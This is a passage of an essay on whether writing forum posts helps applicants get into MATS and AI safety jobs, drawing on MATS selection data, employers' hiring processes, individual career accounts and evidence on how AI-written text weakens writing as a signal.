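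The Residency's reviewers judge the work itself and don't require a PhD or a long publication record. Shortlisted applicants still face an interview or a paid work test. People whose strongest work is confidential can have their referees vouch for it, so an engineer whose employer forbids publication can apply without a public post.

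## What the MATS selection data show

An analysis by MATS (2026), dated 10 May, gives better evidence of what gets people into MATS in general than a few mentors' preferences and two applicants' accounts. It covers 2,203 applicants to the Summer 2026 cohort and four earlier cohorts whose mentors have since rated their fellows. None of its 31 parts measures forum writing, so it can't show whether posts helped anyone get in. But it includes several related measures, such as published research and referees from the field, and it shows how hard it is to predict from an application who will do well.

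### Where the analysis came from

The analysis has no named author and is published on a separate website from MATS's own. It almost certainly came from MATS staff or someone working for them, because whoever produced it had access to applicants' test scores, referees and mentor ratings, and recommended how to choose the next cohort.

An AI system seems to have done part of the work on MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* The technical notes mention a "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's coding assistant reads instructions from. Some passages explain what each possible result would mean and then stop, as if they had been written before the results came in.

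Several of the summaries also contradict the tables beside them. In one, MATS described successful applicants' scores on a writing test as "visibly higher", although both groups averaged 3.2. The tables are safer to rely on, but they could contain errors too. The author reports fixing a bug that would have left the main outcome blank for every applicant.

### Two outcomes and one statistic

The main outcome is whether at least one stream ranked an applicant, meaning its mentors listed that person as someone they would take. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, streams ranked 189 applicants, or 8.6%. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

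The other outcome is mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme, which covered each fellow's skill in the subject, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. These ratings come closer to showing who did good work than the rankings, which show whom mentors wanted. Mentors had not yet rated the Summer 2026 fellows by May, so all the ratings come from earlier cohorts.

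The analysis mostly uses a statistic called AUC to describe how well a measure predicts whether mentors rank an applicant. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. Suppose two ranked applicants score 9 and 6 on a test, and three unranked applicants score 8, 5 and 4. Pairing each ranked applicant with each unranked one gives six pairs, and the ranked applicant has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If test scores were unrelated to whether mentors ranked an applicant, the AUC would be about 0.5.

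### Whether "publication record" included posts

Human reviewers scored applicants for the eighth and ninth cohorts, the two before Summer 2026, on "publication record", research independence, technical execution and motivation. The publication record score is the closest thing in the data to a measure of public writing.

The analysis doesn't define the earlier publications that counted toward an applicant's score, so it is unclear whether they included forum posts. In its guide for applicants, MATS lists publications and blog posts separately, which suggests that reviewers may have left posts out. But in a report on a 2024 survey of former fellows, MATS treated LessWrong posts as a type of publication. If reviewers had no clear rule, they may also have differed on whether to count posts.

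MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that publication record was the strongest predictor of whether fellows in those two cohorts later published. Models that combined it with other information had AUCs of 0.78 for the eighth cohort and 0.75 for the ninth. These figures are unreliable. The eighth-cohort model used only 21 fellows, ten of whom had published, and its AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97. The ninth cohort had 87 fellows, but only 13 had published, partly because they had finished so recently. MATS also tested each model on the same fellows used to build it, which overstates how well the model predicts.

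The data on later publication came from a tracker that records papers and citations, so the finding is roughly that people who have published before tend to publish again. The analysis can't show whether people with good posts and no papers go on to write papers, which would be more useful for a forum writer to know.

### Engagement with the field, and referees

The table shows how well several measures predicted ranking. The last column gives the range in which the true AUC plausibly lies.

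| Measure | Applicants | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of AI safety engagement | 2,203 | 0.525 | 0.501–0.547 |
| Years of AI safety engagement | 1,235 | 0.597 | 0.549–0.646 |
| Agreement with a reference ordering of AI risks | 2,199 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.688 |
| Research-taste test | 393 | 0.634 | 0.570–0.694 |
| Policy writing test | 82 | 0.533 | 0.378–0.685 |
| Analytical communication, policy applicants | 423 | 0.664 | 0.573–0.742 |
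| Research skills, policy applicants | 423 | 0.790 | 0.730–0.845 |

The first row comes from a question about which kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* shows that the number of kinds they ticked barely predicted ranking. This is very weak evidence against forum writing, because a year of posting, if it counted at all, would have added one to an applicant's total, the same as a short course. MATS suggested replacing the question with one about what applicants had built, published or contributed, where they could naturally mention posts.

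Applicants also put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely they matched a reference ordering. Streams ranked 3.8% of the applicants in the lowest fifth of scores and 15.1% of those in the highest. Regular readers of LessWrong may well find this question easier, since forum users often argue about these risks. If so, the forums could help even people who never post. However, a thoughtful applicant with unusual views could score badly, because the score depends on agreement with the reference ordering as well as understanding of the risks.

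A referee from an AI safety organization seemed to make a bigger difference. Streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had one, compared with 7.2% of everyone else, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* Part of this gap arises because "everyone else" includes 412 applicants with no categorized referee, often because MATS had turned them down before collecting references. Streams ranked only three of them. Without those 412, the ranking rate for applicants who had only other kinds of referee was 8.9%, which narrows the gap from 12.4 percentage points to 10.7.

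The remaining gap may have little to do with what the referees wrote. Someone with a referee at a safety organization has probably worked with that person and so has relevant research to show. Among applicants to the empirical track who reached the mentors, having such a referee had an AUC of only 0.57. In the ninth cohort, mentors rated fellows with such a referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for those without one. But MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having one added nothing once the model included the four reviewers' scores.

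These results fit the idea that posts can help by introducing a writer to people who later vouch for them, but they don't test it, because nobody recorded how applicants met their referees.

### Tests of research taste and writing

In the research-taste test, applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. The test covers some of what a good post can show, such as whether someone can tell a promising question from a poor one. Among the 393 people who took it, test scores predicted ranking about as well as the main application score did. The main score is a weighted total of research, technical and soft skills, which a language model graded from each applicant's materials.

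Streams ranked 47% of the applicants whose test results exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell short. Mentors could probably see these grades, so some may have ranked people because of them. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* hints at this, since streams ranked only three of the 24 people graders caught misusing AI tools on the test, even though their average score was as high as the top group's.

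Test scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the main application score, so the test measured something that the model's reading of a CV had missed. Adding the test score to the main score raised the AUC by about 0.05, but this could have been chance, according to MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* A mentor who reads an applicant's posts might notice the same thing the test did, but no one has compared posts with test results.

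The policy writing test is the only direct evidence on writing, and it is weak. The 16 applicants whom streams ranked and the 66 whom they didn't had the same mean and median scores. With so few applicants, the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38, which would mean that applicants with higher scores were less likely to be ranked, to 0.69, which would make the test quite useful.

In a larger group of policy applicants, MATS found that a score for analytical communication did predict ranking, with an AUC of 0.66, but research skills predicted it better, at 0.79. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that streams ranked none of the 91 applicants with the lowest research scores. If any of them wrote well, that wasn't enough to get them ranked. A policy applicant choosing between two posts to show a mentor should therefore probably pick the one with more original research,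 even if the other is more elegant.

### Why getting in differs from doing well

Applicants to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same coding test, so MATS could compare how scores related to admission with how they related to mentors' later ratings.

| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentor ratings (correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by application |
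|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

Applicants with high coding scores were much more likely to be admitted, but mentors did not later rate them more highly than other fellows. The three correlations between coding scores and mentor ratings each rest on 57 to 71 fellows and could be off by about 0.25 in either direction, but none suggests a strong positive relationship. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* treats this as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants. MATS still kept a coding assessment in its Winter 2027 application.

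The evidence against the test is weaker than it looks, because mentors could only rate people who had got in. As in the hiring studies, this range restriction can hide a real relationship. Suppose eight applicants score 1 to 8 on a coding test, and their mentors would rate them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8 and 7, in that order, if all eight did the fellowship. The test predicts these ratings very well, with a correlation of 0.90. But if the fellowship admits only the top four, the correlation among them is 0.60. If it admits only the top two, the correlation is −1, because the one with the lower test score gets the higher rating.

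MATS doesn't admit people on coding alone, which adds a further distortion. Someone with a poor coding score gets in only if mentors like something else about them, such as their safety research. The weaker coders among fellows therefore tend to be stronger in other ways, and mentors may rate them as highly as the stronger coders even if coding ability helps. This explanation fits the finding that, in all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores received lower ratings for commitment to AI safety.

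The main application score's AUC shows a similar drop, from 0.82 across everyone who applied to the empirical track to 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The first figure is partly circular, since MATS used the score to decide which applicants most mentors would see. MATS also compared the score with results on a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI used for a stream they ran together. The correlation was 0.05 among the 87 people who completed the test. They had all passed several earlier selection stages, so MATS warns in *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* that the correlation would probably be higher among applicants in general.

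The same problem would affect forum posts. If mentors accept some people because of excellent posts, the fellows without posts will be those who impressed them in another way. A study of fellows alone could then find that posts have no predictive value, even if they helped mentors choose well.

All the application measures MATS used together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentor ratings in the three cohorts. The written summary in MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives the share as under 25%, but two of these figures are higher. The figures in the table probably also overstate how much the application explains. The models for the eighth and ninth cohorts seem to use nine measures each, and nine random numbers would explain about 14% of the variation among 67 fellows and 17% among 55. For the seventh cohort, the application measures did no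 better than chance.

On their own, the human reviewers' four scores, including publication record, explained 16% of the variation in the eighth cohort and 18% in the ninth. An automated count of the skills on applicants' CVs explained 5% and 6%, according to MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* That count was a simplified version of the system MATS used in 2026, so the comparison doesn't show that human reviewers outperform the full system, but it gives some support to having a person read an applicant's work.

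Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from the ratings themselves. Mentors were meant to judge four separate qualities, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the differences between fellows. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) pointed out in a review of the Summer 2023 programme that mentors also have different standards. MATS has separately graded fellows' research plans, and its *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that those grades correlate only weakly with the mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts). If two judgments of the same fellow's work agree so little, a post written a year earlier is unlikely to predict either well.

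### What former fellows think helped them

Surveys of former fellows also give evidence of what counts in the field after selection. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 participants in its first four programmes, 46% of those it could have reached. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the fellowship. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%. Most thought their publication might not have happened without MATS.

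Many fellows' forum writing came out of the fellowship and may have played no part in their selection. The fact that successful researchers post on LessWrong therefore doesn't show that posting helped them get in.

Some of the same people doubted how much posts would help their careers. MATS had earlier asked summer 2023 fellows, the last group in that survey, what stood between them and a successful alignment career. By the end of the programme, 75% named their publication record, which was a larger share than at the start and larger than for any other obstacle. Rocket and colleagues suggested that the share rose because fellows had learned about obstacles they had underestimated, or had solved other problems first. Fewer fellows would presumably have named their publication record if employers and funders accepted a LessWrong post as enough of a publication. One former fellow, who was planning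 several independent projects, didn't want to write up a result, get some LessWrong upvotes and then see the work forgotten.

Asked in the 2024 survey how MATS had helped in job applications, 49% of respondents mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned career capital that employers could easily recognize. Of the 123 respondents to a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, according to MATS's May 2026 analysis. According to the accompanying summary, people named skills less often than connections, but the table shows the reverse. Neither list includes public writing as a separate item, although a post could have contributed to any of these benefits.

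Former fellows chose whether to answer the surveys, and those with good jobs in the field were probably more willing to. They were also guessing at why they had done well. An applicant may have credited a reference when the employer hired them for a paper. The surveys also don't include anyone MATS rejected, so they can't show how people with similar forum posts did without the fellowship.

### A study that would settle the question

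MATS could begin with records it already has. It could ask past applicants for their forum usernames, since many people post under pseudonyms, and have researchers rate the posts each applicant published before applying, without knowing who got in. MATS could then check whether applicants with highly rated posts were more likely to be ranked than others with similar papers, referees and test scores. This would need few resources, but a link between posts and ranking might still reflect another factor, such as how much free time an applicant had.

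An experiment could show whether mentors use posts. Applicants would submit links to their writing, and MATS would show mentors the links for a random half of these applicants. Suppose 440 applicants in one round, about a fifth of the total, had posts to submit. If streams ranked 10% of the applicants whose links were hidden, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if streams ranked at least about 19% of the others. A smaller effect would take several rounds to find. Some mentors would also recognize applicants' names or search for their posts, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

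Range restriction would make it harder to find out whether posts predict good work. The best solution would be to award a few places by lottery to borderline applicants, some with posts and some without, and compare their later ratings. MATS might be reluctant, since mentors' time is scarce and Rocket and colleagues wrote that they would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one. An easier alternative would be to give all applicants the same research task, have graders mark it without seeing names, and check whether people with better posts did better. That would avoid most of the restriction, but it would test a few hours' work instead of several months'.

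Would-be writers want to know whether publishing posts would improve their own chances. Athey (2026) studied a similar question in Poland, where two programmes to help women move into technology jobs had more applicants than places. Participants were chosen at random and compared with the applicants who missed out. After a year, the programme that helped women produce credible evidence of their skills had raised employment in technology by 11 percentage points, and the one that helped them build professional networks had raised it by 15.

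The two programmes resemble two of the ways a forum post might help, as a signal and as an introduction. MATS turned down about 2,000 applicants for Summer 2026, and a study could recruit people like them. A random third would get an editor and a deadline for publishing a research post, another third would get introductions to researchers, and the rest would get neither. A year later, the study would compare how many in each group had won a grant, a fellowship place or a job. Some people in the last group would write posts anyway, so the study would measure the value of getting help with a post. That is close to what someone needs to know when deciding whether to spend 40 hours writing one.

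## How AI safety employers weigh public writing

Research grantmakers usually have little more to go on than a proposal, some past work and a few referees. Employers can also set tests, hold several interviews and run trials lasting days or weeks, so they can weigh a blog post against more direct evidence. Few AI safety employers with published hiring guidance ask for blog posts.

Anthropic is the main exception. In July 2025, its *Join the team* page advised applicants to open their résumé with direct evidence of ability, such as independent research, significant open-source work or "an insightful blog post". The rewritten page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still gave this advice in November 2026 but asked for a "thoughtful" post. Anthropic also says that it cares about what people can do, "not where you learned to do it", and that about half its technical staff had no previous experience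 of machine learning.

The advice applies to any good blog post, so an essay on LessWrong has no stated advantage over one on a personal site. A recruiter will probably notice a post at the top of a résumé, but Anthropic doesn't promise that anyone will read it. The interviews then test other things, with technical candidates writing code live and others talking through how they approach problems. Anthropic gives no feedback on résumés or interviews, so applicants rarely find out whether a post helped.

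### Short notes and long tests

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team asks for much less writing. In a 2026 hiring post on the Alignment Forum, it encouraged applicants to add a note to their CV, with one paragraph on why they would suit the team and one on why they want to join. It asked for "simple blunt language" and promised that a person would read the note. The team finds it hard to tell from a CV whether someone shares its concern about extreme risks from AI, so applicants who haven't worked on those risks need to explain why they want to start. A post the applicant wrote about those risks two years earlier would support that explanation better than a new statement of enthusiasm, although the team doesn't ask for earlier posts.

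Applicants who pass this screen have a short interview that is "deliberately not something that rewards loads of practice". A fairly small number go on to about four more interviews, and a very small number then meet individual teams. Candidates can use coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) in the engineering interviews, and the team expects most people who don't use them to fail. It also asks people not to email its members individually, because they get too many messages to answer. Messaging researchers directly, as Wentworth advises, is therefore a poor way to approach this team, though it invites questions in the comments.

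METR, the nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, judges applicants "primarily through work tests", according to its March 2026 advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. METR's *Careers* lists a code screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, though a candidate may not face all of them. People who fit no current vacancy can submit a form with their CV and an explanation of how they might contribute, according to METR (2026). They could mention a forum post there, but METR warns that it may not look at the form for some time.

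The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on mathematical problems in alignment, considers people with no research record. They take a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, have a half-hour call and spend a day at the office. But ARC expects to make immediate full-time offers only to people with a "legible research track-record". Others can join as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expects to invite about half of them to stay. Good published work could therefore let an applicant skip the trial period. ARC doesn't define a track record, so a forum post containing an original proof might count towards one.

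FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, wants its scientists to have a PhD or several years of research experience (*Research Scientist*). Its *Research Engineer* lists publications or open-source contributions among the qualifications for engineers. Timaeus, a small alignment research group, asks for referees and notes that good references "can notably strengthen" an application (*Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles*). Redwood Research, which studies how to stay safe from AI systems that might work against their users, looks for a deep interest in AI safety and strong communication skills, plus machine-learning and software experience for technical jobs.

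| Employer | What it looks for on paper | How it tests candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent research, blog posts, open-source work | Interviews, with live coding for technical jobs |
| Google DeepMind safety team | CV and a two-paragraph note | Short interview, about four longer ones, team matching |
| METR | CV; for researchers, the ability to write great papers | Code screen, take-home tests, interviews, trial of about two days |
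| ARC | Strong theoretical background; a research record for immediate full-time offers | Three-hour test, call, day at the office |
| Redwood Research | Interest in AI safety, communication, technical experience | Not described on its careers page |
| FAR.AI, engineers | Publications or open-source work among the qualifications | 72-minute coding test, call, two interviews, paid trial of one to two weeks |
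| Timaeus | References | 30-minute technical interview |

In processes like these, a post can help most at the start. In a hypothetical example, an employer lets 10% of applicants past the first screen and makes offers to 5% of those, so a typical applicant has a 0.5% chance of an offer. If a post triples her chance of passing the screen, her overall chance rises to 1.5%, provided she does as well on the tests as the others who reach them. If the job requires programming and she can't program, the post won't get her the job because she will fail the test.

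### What hiring managers told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed employers about who they want to hire. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues spoke to 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts in early 2024. They divided researchers into three types. "Connectors" produce original ideas that link theory to experiments. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Amplifiers" make other people more productive by managing and communicating.

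Safety teams at large AI companies and the smallest research groups mostly wanted Iterators. Groups of 10 to 30 people had a greater need for Amplifiers. Few organizations wanted another Connector unless that person already had a strong record, partly because the founder had usually started the organization to pursue their own research vision. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Yet yams and colleagues saw many aspiring Connectors apply to MATS and similar programmes. Someone who writes only conceptual posts is probably competing for the scarcest jobs.

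The update draws on 23 interviews from the last quarter of 2025. MATS found that many organizations had the money to hire but too few senior people to supervise newcomers. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and relied most on having worked with the candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. MATS reported that this gave employers "far richer evidence than credentials, interviews, or even publications". Employers who value this evidence above publications presumably value it above forum posts too.

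Employers largely ignored generic academic references, because professors routinely call their students brilliant, and gave much more weight to references from known AI safety researchers whose standards they understood. They wanted to hear about a candidate's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Someone who knows the candidate only from LessWrong comments can hardly judge speed or independence, so a post is more likely to produce a useful reference if it leads to a joint project.

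These findings favour MATS, which gives fellows a mentor who can write this sort of reference. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews, and summarised impressions without giving counts. Employers may also trust references too much. In MATS's own data, having a referee from a safety organization had no predictive value beyond reviewers' scores.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, puts less emphasis on connections. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he advised applicants to get good at the work and provide "legible evidence" of it. He thought a social network helps a bit but can't make up for weak skills, and he doubted that practising interview puzzles makes much difference. In his experience, hiring involves some luck but is fairly meritocratic. The two views are compatible if trusted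 referees mainly vouch for applicants' skill, but capable people whom no referee knows will find the system less fair than Hobbhahn did.

### How much it matters in each kind of job

Writing forum posts is most like the job in conceptual research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*, Redwood writes papers and blog posts about the risks from misaligned AI and shares them with AI companies and governments. An applicant who has published a good post on these risks has already done some of the same kind of work.

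Even so, most of the people yams and colleagues interviewed didn't think anyone could reliably spot a good conceptual researcher from a document. They preferred to have candidates talk at length with several experts, usually over weeks. Such researchers often go unrecognized until they are contributing to the field or talking regularly with people in it. A post can start those conversations, and a long exchange in the comments is a public version of one.

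Demand for conceptual researchers may be growing. Most of the technical organizations in MATS's later interviews expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments. But the same organizations still wanted Iterators at the end of 2025. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked the 2024 report's predictions, MATS replied that it had not done so formally.

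Employers hiring for experimental research can look at papers and code. Yams and colleagues suggest that, of two researchers who have spent equally long in academia, the better Iterator is the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of similar quality. An essay about AI risk doesn't help an applicant under this rule, but a post that reports an experiment and links to working code might help quite a lot, especially if the applicant hasn't had time to publish a paper.

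Employers also want researchers who report their results honestly. Anthropic, in an advertisement for interpretability researchers, looks for people who like "writing up and communicating" their results, even null ones. A post about a failed experiment is good evidence of this, though a writer hoping for karma may be tempted not to publish it. METR wants researchers who reliably notice "important but subtle methodological limitations". A careful criticism of a published AI evaluation would show that ability, but METR's work tests can check for it under the same conditions for every applicant.

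Public writing matters less in engineering. In an advertisement for an engineer to run its cloud systems, METR asked for at least eight years of professional experience and listed familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" only as optional. Apollo Research described its software jobs as less public-facing than its research jobs. At the large AI companies, the engineers who build safety measures into products often transfer from other teams because they already know the company's systems. According to MATS, people can't learn this work outside those companies, so reading and posting can't replace experience there.

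Some employers don't sharply separate engineering from research. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews, and tells them that engineers there do a lot of research. An engineer could be hired for their coding ability and still use a post to show an interest in research questions.

Policy jobs involve a lot of writing, but most of it is unlike a LessWrong post. Employers told MATS that governance work is largely explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos, briefs and reports. They also said many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works and need experience inside it. A 6,000-word post for readers who already know the debate shows little about whether someone can do this work, and a two-page brief on the same question would be a better sample. The work also requires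 getting along with people who disagree and accepting partial wins, so a history of fierce arguments in comment sections could put an employer off. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, so its findings on governance are less certain.

Operations staff need the least public writing. Yams and colleagues call management experience a strong sign of a good Amplifier and report that organizations often hire Amplifiers with little prior exposure to AI safety. In *Hiring*, Sleight (2025) sought "experienced operators" to design and lead research programmes at Constellation, a centre in Berkeley that houses several AI safety groups. He said the same kind of role had got him into the field.

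Opinionated forum posts might even count against a candidate for one of these jobs, because they would show an employer the candidate's firm views. Several employers told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision and taste seemed less willing to compromise. They therefore preferred people with good social skills and some familiarity with AI safety to people with firm views on strategy who might not cooperate with the existing leadership.

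### Accounts of being hired and turned down

Nate Soares's hiring at MIRI is an unusually well-documented case of a job that followed public writing. In August 2013 he was a software engineer at Google with degrees in computer science and economics but little formal training in mathematical logic. Over the next 18 weeks he spent almost 500 hours studying mathematics. He finished five textbooks and read parts of two more, posting reviews as he went, and summarized two MIRI papers. MIRI invited him to the first two days of a workshop that December and said he could stay longer if things went well. They did, and he helped another participant, Benja Fallenstein, discover a new result.

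MIRI then made Soares a research associate, an unpaid position. It hired him full-time in April 2014 and made him its executive director in June 2015. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares (2014) wrote that he had "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people", but didn't explain how. The reviews probably helped. Reading a stack of mathematics textbooks and explaining them in public takes much longer for someone who doesn't understand them, so the reviews were a signal in Spence's sense. But Soares had also been donating to MIRI, and a job at Google is also a signal.

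His employer's account does not directly credit the posts. *Recent Hires at MIRI* (MIRI, 2014) mentions that he had worked through much of MIRI's course list in time for the workshop, and praises the ways he contributed there, "including writing". The reviews may have helped him get the invitation, but MIRI attributed the hire to what it had seen him do in person.

The same announcement covers two people whose work MIRI also knew beforehand. Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed to several new results. Katja Grace, whom MIRI hired part-time, had written a research report for it on progress in algorithms. Her writing clearly counted, but she did it for MIRI, and the announcement mentions no blog posts. More than a decade later, employers told MATS that they still trusted direct experience of working with someone more than anything else.

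Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in November 2025 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of public writing in a senior career. He publishes essays on his own site, and Anthropic hired him to help design the character of its model Claude, a job in which writing and philosophy presumably matter a lot. But he had also spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he joined and later led a team that studied questions such as how soon powerful AI might arrive. Carlsmith showed his post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), to both organizations before publishing it, but he spoke only for himself, so it is not Anthropic's explanation of why it chose him.

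*An AI Safety Career Switch Postmortem* describes another case, in which a master's student in Canada met a senior civil servant who was looking for research on AI safety. Every couple of weeks, the student emailed him summaries of papers, then posted adapted versions on a personal site. The student also got a government internship. The summaries may have helped, but so may the university department, which had excellent government contacts and introduced the student to quite a few officials. If the writing helped, it was probably because one well-placed person received something useful by email, not because strangers found it online.

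In late summer 2022, Hobbhahn reached the final stages at several AI safety organizations but got no offers. He thought each had made the right choice, because the successful candidate always seemed a clearly better fit. His account is useful because he later helped run a research organization and has an employer's perspective, but that later role may also make it easier for him than for most people to accept the rejections as fair.

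Others write while still outside the field's organizations. *Stop Applying and Get to Work* (2025), posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, describes about seven months spent mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, which the applicant found discouraging. It advises readers in the same position to find something that needs doing and do it without waiting for approval. This would produce work that a later employer could see, but the advice is for people who can motivate themselves and have enough savings to go without a salary for a while.

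People with excellent posts who applied for jobs without success are harder to find. The closest case is the hobbyist whose year of posts didn't win him an LTFF grant. Rejected job applicants must include similar people, but they have little reason to announce their rejections. Doing so could hurt their next application, and few people want to argue in public that their own posts deserved better.

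### Why success stories overstate the effect

People who get jobs are more likely to write about how they did it, and readers are more likely to share what they write. Good researchers may also both post more and get hired more often, even if the posts make no difference. Together, these problems can make public writing look more useful for getting hired than it is.

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for research jobs and 200 of them are strong candidates. In this invented group, 60% of the strong candidates and 20% of the others write public posts. The employers never look at the posts. They select by tests, and hire 25% of the strong candidates and 5% of the others.

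| | Job seekers | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote posts | 280 (120 strong) | 38 | 13.6% |
| Wrote no posts | 720 (80 strong) | 52 | 7.2% |

People who post get jobs almost twice as often as people who don't, even though the posts have no effect. The whole difference arises because strong candidates make up 43% of the people who post, compared with 11% of those who don't.

Now suppose half of the 38 successful writers publish an account of how they got hired, but only one in 50 of the 242 unsuccessful writers describes their attempt. Readers would find 19 success stories and about five accounts of failure. They might conclude that about four in five people who post get hired, when the true figure is about one in seven.

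First-hand accounts can also miss a real effect of forum writing. Hiring managers who read the forums may already have a good opinion of an applicant from their posts and never mention it, so the applicant credits the interview. And if a post leads to a recommendation years later, both the new employee and the employer will probably credit the recommendation.

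## What AI-written text does to the value of writing

Selectors who read an applicant's posts can no longer be sure that the applicant wrote them. A language model can produce a fluent, well-organized essay in seconds, so a good post may now take a weak applicant little more effort than it takes a strong one. In Spence's signaling model, selectors would then no longer be able to use posts to tell the two apart.

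How much value a post loses as a signal depends on which applicants AI helps most. The table uses the same invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 of them strong, and varies the share of strong applicants and the share of other applicants who have a good public post.

| Situation | Strong applicants with a good post | Weak applicants with a good post | Chance of being strong, with a post | Chance of being strong, without one |
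|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |
| AI helps only weak applicants | 40% | 20% | 18% | 7.7% |
| Every strong applicant responds by posting | 100% | 20% | 36% | 0% |
| AI helps both, but strong applicants more | 80% | 8% | 53% | 2.4% |

In the second row, 180 weak applicants and 40 strong ones have a good post, so seeing one raises the estimated chance that an applicant is strong from 10% to only 18% (40/220). Even if all 100 strong applicants had a good post, the estimate would reach only 36%, and they would each need one just to avoid being ruled out.

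The last row shows that AI could also make posts more informative. Bo Cowgill, whose research is the subject of the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that the effect depends on conditions and that AI sometimes reveals skill more clearly. Someone who understands a subject can catch a model's mistakes and push it towards a better argument. Nobody has measured which row best describes the forums.

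### What still counts in a post

Readers can now infer little about an author from polish, clear structure or a command of the house style. Summaries of other people's research have lost value too. In 2021, the LTFF's Adam Gleave learned a lot about Adam Shimi from a literature review Shimi had written, but today a model could draft something similar in minutes.

An original result keeps more of its value than the prose describing it, because readers can check the result even if AI wrote the prose. But AI can also write the code and run much of the experiment, so a result is now weaker evidence that the author could do the work alone. This matters more to an employer hiring a programmer than to a funder who mainly wants the result.

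A dated record of posts is hard to fake, because someone can use a model to write 20 posts in an afternoon but can't spread them over the previous two years. Posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are especially unlikely to owe much to AI, which gives people who started early an advantage over those entering the field now.

Replies to critics are weaker evidence than they seem, since an author can paste an objection into a model and post the answer. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, the moderators Tremlett and Francis (2026) describe a user who builds a reputation by having a model write thoughtful replies to popular posts, and say they would ban that person. A long exchange with a specialist is better evidence, particularly if it leads the author to give up a claim or rerun an experiment.

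### Evidence from freelance hiring

The most detailed evidence on how AI-written text affects writing as a signal comes from freelance programming. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants name a price and send a short proposal, much like a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job. They gave double weight to tailoring, but gave no tailoring points to proposals that nearly copied the applicant's earlier ones. They used click records to measure how long applicants spent on their applications.

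Before ChatGPT, improving a proposal by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as lowering their bid by $25.67, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Applicants who took longer wrote better proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85, and the quality of a proposal no longer predicted a five-star rating. The time an applicant spent still predicted one, but employers can't see it. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

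With AI, the average proposal score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and scores varied more than before. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the applicant from the difference.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the market before ChatGPT with proposals removed as a signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes the extreme case in which writing conveys nothing.

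Forum posts should keep more of their value as a signal than these proposals, which averaged 89 words and took applicants about a minute and a half, including reading the job description. Such proposals have almost no value except as a sign of effort, whereas a post can contain research. The parts of a post that show only effort are likely to lose their value too.

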